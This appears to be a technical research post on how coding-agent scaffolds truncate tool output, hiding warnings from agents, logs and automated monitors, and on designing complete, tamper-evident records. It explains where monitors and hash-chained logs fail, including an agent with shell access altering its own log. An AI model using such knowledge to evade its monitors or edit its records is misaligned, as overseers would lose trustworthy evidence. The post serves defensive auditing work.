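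This is one user's report, but the problem could easily mislead a reviewer. Someone who opened a few entries on the web page would find them complete and might assume the exported file was too. An automated monitor working from the export would have about four lines of the migration's output.

### What reviewers and monitors can detect

An automated monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads an agent's log and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. If the scaffold removes the warning before writing the log, the migration that skipped 312 rows can leave the same entry as one that skipped none. The monitor is then equally likely to raise an alarm in either case, just as an agent that receives the same shortened text in both cases is equally likely to open the full output.

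Suppose 1,000 migrations leave identical log entries, the scaffold removed a warning from the output of 10 of them, and the monitor flags 2% of such entries. It will flag about 20 migrations, but on average only 0.2 of the 10 that had a warning. Choosing 20 at random would work just as well. Neither a more capable monitor nor a careful human reviewer could do better with the same log.

Comparing the agent's report with the log doesn't help either. If they match, that is good evidence that the agent accurately described what it received, but no evidence that the migration went well.

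A second log adds little if it records the output after the same truncation. Arjmandi had two records of each run, and both contained the same short previews. Making the log append-only didn't help, because this protects an entry only after the software has written it.

A record of the original length can show a reviewer where text is missing, though it can't restore a lost warning. In *TurnCost*'s data, less than 1% of tool results had a truncation marker. If the markers are reliable, a reviewer looking for losses from truncation can concentrate on those results instead of treating every result as suspect.

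A result with no truncation marker is certain to be complete only if every layer marks its cuts. Codex's head-and-tail buffer dropped bytes without marking the gap, and a command such as `pytest | tail -n 20` discards text before the scaffold can count it. A log that records only the scaffold's final cut may not show either loss.

Missing entries are just as hard to interpret as missing text. If an organisation uses a script to supply the login details for Claude Code's telemetry and the script fails, the monitoring system receives nothing until the script works again. A project's settings can also turn off the export of a type of telemetry, unless the organisation has fixed that setting centrally. UK AISI fixed a bug in Inspect that dropped other tasks' sandbox entries while one task was suppressing its own.

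A monitor that scans only for suspicious text would flag nothing in any of these cases. It would also have to check for expected entries to distinguish a session with little activity from one whose records never arrived.

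## How can the record stay complete when the model sees only part?

A scaffold can save more than fits in the model's context window. It can store each tool's full output once, outside the conversation, and give the model a shortened version. It also has to log how it shortened the output.

### What to log for each result

The customer migration printed 120,000 bytes, with a warning about 312 skipped rows at line 1,400. If the scaffold gives the model the first and last 15,000 bytes, its log entry could look like this:

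```
{
  "call": 47,
  "requested": "python migrate.py",
  "ran": "python migrate.py",
  "ended_by": "exit",
  "exit_statuses": [0],
  "produced": {
    "bytes": 120000,
    "hash": "9f2c...",
    "file": "store/9f2c...",
    "complete": true
  },
  "changes": [{
    "by": "scaffold",
    "rule": "keep first and last 15000 bytes",
    "removed": [[15000, 105000]],
    "inserted": "[1,500 lines removed. Full output: /outputs/47.txt]\n"
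  }],
  "delivered": {
    "bytes": 30052,
    "hash": "41be...",
    "file": "store/41be...",
    "first_request": 48
  },
  "previous_entry": "c07a..."
}
```

**The command.** `requested` and `ran` differ when a tool such as RTK changes the command before it reaches the shell. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, also separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran. `ended_by` distinguishes a normal exit from a timeout or a cancellation. `exit_statuses` is a list because each program in a pipeline has its own status.

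**The produced output.** `bytes` is the original length, which the archive of *Harness or Model?* lacked. The hash is a short code computed from the text. Changing the text changes the hash, so a reviewer can check that the stored file is still the one the scaffold saved. The hash is also the file name, so the scaffold stores identical outputs only once. `complete` is false if the scaffold stopped capturing early.

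Each layer that changes the text adds an item to the record with its rule, the ranges it removed and any text it inserted. A reviewer who searches the stored file will find the warning at byte 83,940, which is within the removed range of 15,000 to 105,000, so this result didn't include it. Unless a later entry shows that the agent opened the full output, its report of a clean migration was wrong but honest.

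After a simple cut, a reviewer could rebuild the text delivered to the model from the ranges and the marker. A summary by a language model contains new words, so the scaffold has to store it. If nothing changed the output, both hashes are the same and there is only one file. `first_request` is the first model call that included the delivered text. If the scaffold later replaces the result with a placeholder, that replacement needs its own entry.

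Each log entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But a program that controls the whole log can recompute every hash. *Hearsay* (2026), which sets criteria for auditing the records that scaffolds write, therefore doesn't accept a chain signed only by the scaffold. It requires a second writer or an external anchor. One way to provide an anchor is to regularly send the latest hash to a system that the scaffold can't change.

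The scaffold can fill in `delivered` correctly only if no other software changes the text afterwards. Paritok, a proxy between coding agents and model providers, does change it. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, its makers, Chen and Shi (2026), describe how a small language model shortens file contents and tool results to about a quarter of their size. The scaffold's transcript can then contain a whole file although the model received a version about a quarter as long. In this setup, the proxy has to log the delivered text under the same call number.

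### A test of a similar design

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the closest published match, software that writes a hash-chained record whenever text moves between the agent's environment, the model's context, the saved history and long-term memory. The records contain mainly identifiers and hashes, and a separate store holds the full text.

They tested it on 240 agent runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. In 98.3% of the 120 faulty runs, the full records pointed to the step that caused the fault, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls only. Removing the fields that show what each rewrite kept or dropped lowered the 98.3% to 83.3%, or 18 fewer runs.

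Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records for finding them, so a good result was likely. None of the six kinds of fault was a truncated tool result, and the closest was a compaction that dropped one of the user's instructions. The test supports recording what a rewrite removes, but it doesn't measure how often such a log would help a reviewer find a lost warning.

Even an exact copy of a request may not include everything that influenced the model, because model servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of open-weight models in which such results, left over from an abandoned part of the conversation, changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the requests no longer contained the abandoned text. They expect this mainly in sessions that keep their state on the server, and they recommend logging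 an identifier for that state where the server provides one.

### How much space the full output takes

*TurnCost* gives the share of each kind of turn and the average size of its result, which together give an average of about 450 tokens per turn:

| Kind of turn | Share of turns | Average result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files or running commands | 67.4% | 294 tokens | 198 tokens |
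| Editing | 29.9% | 787 tokens | 235 tokens |
| Finishing the task | 1.6% | 1,259 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Thinking | 1.1% | 6 tokens | 0 tokens |

At four bytes per token, a run of 100 turns produces 100 × 450 × 4 = 180,000 bytes, or about 180 KB.

This estimate is low because the scaffolds had already capped the largest results and the collection excluded runs that reached their turn limit. Rare outputs can also be far larger than average. One 64 MiB output, the most Claude Code saves in one file, takes as much space as all the tool output from about 370 average runs.

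If the scaffold saved every complete request instead, the repeated tool output from the same 100 turns would take up about 8.9 MB, roughly 50 times as much. A log can avoid this repetition by listing the hashes of the texts in each request.

The log entries are small, but not negligible next to results of this size. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, the record of an action averaged 711 bytes, and the record of what the agent then observed averaged 421 bytes. Over 100 tool calls, that adds about 113 KB. Writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

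A company with a million such runs a day would store about 290 GB daily, or nearly 9 TB a month. Agents that work through a graphical interface need much more storage because the log must include screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand recorded steps take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

### Secrets, retention and vendor limits

For most coding agents, sensitive data in the store is a bigger problem than the store's size. A command that lists environment variables also prints any access keys among them, and a migration's warnings might include customers' names. A complete store keeps all of this text in one place, including some that truncation would have discarded.

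Joshi lists unredacted secrets in saved output among the faults that scaffold builders should test for. He describes a test that runs a tool whose output contains a secret, then checks both the saved file and the text sent to the model. Redaction usually relies on patterns, so it can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format, just as an error filter can miss an unfamiliar error.

Keeping a plain hash of the original text in the log can also expose what was redacted. If the redacted file lacks only a four-digit PIN, anyone with access to the file and the log can try all 10,000 possibilities and see which one reproduces the hash. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key. Shah and Kathrotia propose keyed hashes for identifiers in the log, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for the full text.

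The longer an organisation keeps the text, the more a leak can expose, but a short retention period, such as Claude Code's default of 30 days, can destroy the evidence before anyone looks for it. One compromise is to delete the text after a fixed period and keep the log entries. A reviewer could still see that the scaffold removed 90,000 bytes from the output, but not that those bytes included a warning. When an agent has copied something into its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source for as long as the memory exists.

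Monitoring systems often can't hold the full text. By default, Claude Code's detailed telemetry would store about half of the migration's output. It is safer to send only the log entry to the monitoring system and keep the text in the organisation's own storage. This doesn't help if the vendor cuts the output before the customer receives it, as OpenAI does in the hosted version of its shell tool.

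### Systems that record more than usual

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built TRACE, a framework for experiments on agents, on the open-source scaffold Pi. Before each model call, TRACE logs the complete context that the scaffold assembled. It also logs the request sent to the provider, so comparing the two would reveal a change made in between. The framework records tool calls and changes to files in the agent's workspace too.

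Hagar used TRACE for 3,000 short runs in which models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The search tool returned prepared excerpts, so the full text behind each one was known in advance. With an ordinary tool, the full text may not be known in advance, and Hagar doesn't list a tool's uncut output as a separate record.

LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) helps reviewers trace an agent's claims back to the commands, files and tests that support them. It runs alongside Codex and copies the session transcript unchanged. This protects the record from later edits, but anything Codex cut before writing the transcript is missing from the copy too.

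LEDGER also receives events from Codex while the agent works, but these may not cover every tool, so Kim and colleagues treat the transcript as the main source. Their software flags transcript rows that are missing or of an unfamiliar type. An ordinary row would probably pass these checks even if Codex had removed a warning from it. A language model then links the records into a graph for the reviewer. Because these links can be wrong, the interface also lets the reviewer open the original records.

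When OpenHands replaces older messages with a summary, it logs the request and the resulting summary as events, according to Barbaste and colleagues. A reviewer can replay these events to find when a test failure dropped out of the model's input. Another agent, Hermes, ends the session at each compaction and starts a new one linked to it, so the old history remains intact. Neither method recovers text that the scaffold cut from a tool's output before the output entered the conversation.

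A scaffold could combine these approaches by saving the output before any cut, logging the request after the last cut, and adding an event for each later change.

### Protecting late errors within a small budget

A complete record helps a reviewer afterwards, but by then the agent may have deleted the old customer table. The shortened result should therefore make problems visible while the agent is still working. For the migration, it could look like this:

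```
Exit status 0. 2,000 lines, 0 errors, 1 warning.
Copied batch 1
...
[Lines 251 to 1,750 removed, including 1 warning.
To find it: grep -n WARNING /outputs/47.txt]
...
Done
```

#### Status and counts outside the size limit

The scaffold counts errors and warnings in the full output before cutting it, then adds a line with these totals and the exit status. This line is exempt from the limit, so the scaffold keeps it however long the output is.

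There appears to be no published test of such counts with long command output. The best indirect evidence is from Zhao and colleagues' reservation searches, where the newest models always checked for a second match if the tool gave a total of two. The counts miss any message whose wording doesn't match the rules, and are useless when ordinary progress lines contain words such as "error", as in one of Oin's compiler logs.

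#### Cuts on whole records

Removing whole list items instead of cutting the output at a fixed character position keeps JSON valid, as Sehgal and colleagues confirmed by replaying stored results. But the shortened list may still lack the record the agent needs. The agent is more likely to notice that something is missing if the server reports how many records it removed.

#### Reserved space for standard error

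Codex reserves space for standard error, which stops ordinary output from crowding out error messages. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published results on whether this helps agents catch more failures. The reserved space doesn't help when programs report problems on standard output, as many test programs do. It should also include the end of standard error, which Codex leaves out, because a fatal message is likely to be there.

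#### The status of every program in a pipe

Mehtiyev and colleagues measured how often pipes hid a failure, but they didn't test whether `pipefail`, the shell option that reveals such failures, would have changed what the agents did.

The option can also cause false alarms. In `git log | head -n 5`, `head` stops reading after five lines. If `git log` is still writing, the operating system ends it with a failing status, although nothing went wrong. Bash also stores each program's exit status in a variable called `PIPESTATUS`. A scaffold could read it immediately after the command and report "pytest 1, tail 0", so the model can judge which failure matters.

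To save the text that `tail` drops, the agent can add another program to the pipe:

```
pytest 2>&1 | tee /tmp/test.txt | tail -n 20
```

`tee` writes everything it receives to a file and also passes it on. This works only if the agent includes `tee` when it first runs the command, so it may be simpler to instruct agents to let the scaffold shorten the output.

#### Saving whenever anything is cut

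If the scaffold uses the same threshold for cutting and saving, it can't leave a gap like the one in Cursor's command-line program. The agent should get a read-only copy, so it can't change the stored original.

Results are mixed on whether it helps to let the agent retrieve the original text. Paritok keeps that text and gives the agent a tool for retrieving it. When Chen and Shi removed this tool, the agent pieced the text together through repeated searches and file reads. It took 46 turns and cost $1.85, which was 3.2 times the cost with the tool. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found no measurable benefit from their recall tool.

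The difference may be that their agents had already read the removed text, while Paritok compresses files whose exact text the agent may need for an edit. Chen and Shi's figure also comes from the product's makers and is apparently based on very few runs.

Saving the output to a file helps keep the record complete even if the agent never opens the file. But the file will lack anything that a pipe, a filter or the tool itself removed before the output was saved.

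#### Markers with instructions

A marker should give the size and position of the gap and a command for retrieving the text. In *TurnCost*'s data, agents made a narrower request more often when the marker included advice, though the advice wasn't randomly assigned. Agents rarely open full outputs without a reason, and an instruction doesn't give them one. The marker in the example also reports a warning, which gives the agent a reason to run the suggested search, but that search misses whatever the count misses.

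### Checking the system itself

Sometimes a tool's complete output is wrong, as with RTK's false reports of success. Shah and Kathrotia cite the ToolMaze benchmark, in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code. A complete log of such output only preserves false information, so someone has to check what actually changed.

Software can record file changes automatically. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that compares its working folder before and after each command and logs which files changed, along with their hashes. If a neighbouring step could have caused a change, the assistant labels the change's link to the command "inferred" instead of "observed".

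The software also marks the gaps in its record. If the folder contains more than 20,000 files, for example, it marks the step as too large to compare fully. For a file above 512 MB, it records the size and time and notes that there is no hash.

The application writes this log itself and gives the agent no tool for changing it. But the log is a plain-text file in the same project folder, and the agent can run shell commands, so a command could alter the log unless the operating system blocks access.

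Independent observers make a faulty record easier to notice. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes three: a proxy that records MCP calls, a shell hook that records commands, and a program that watches for file changes. After the session, another program compares their records with the agent's own account and calculates how well they match.

A file comparison wouldn't reveal the missing customers, because they belong in a database. Counting the rows in both tables normally would. But if the agent had run the script again after a timeout and copied 312 other customers twice, both tables would contain 50,000 rows. Comparing the customers' identifiers avoids this problem:

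```sql
SELECT id FROM old_customers
EXCEPT
SELECT id FROM new_customers;
```

The query returns the identifiers in the old table that are missing from the new one, in this case 312. It doesn't check whether the other fields are correct, which would require comparing the full records.

A scaffold can't work out the right check for every command. The person who requests the migration should specify the check in advance, and the agent should need a passing result before it can delete the old table. The log should include the query, its result and the time it ran, because later changes to either table could alter the result.
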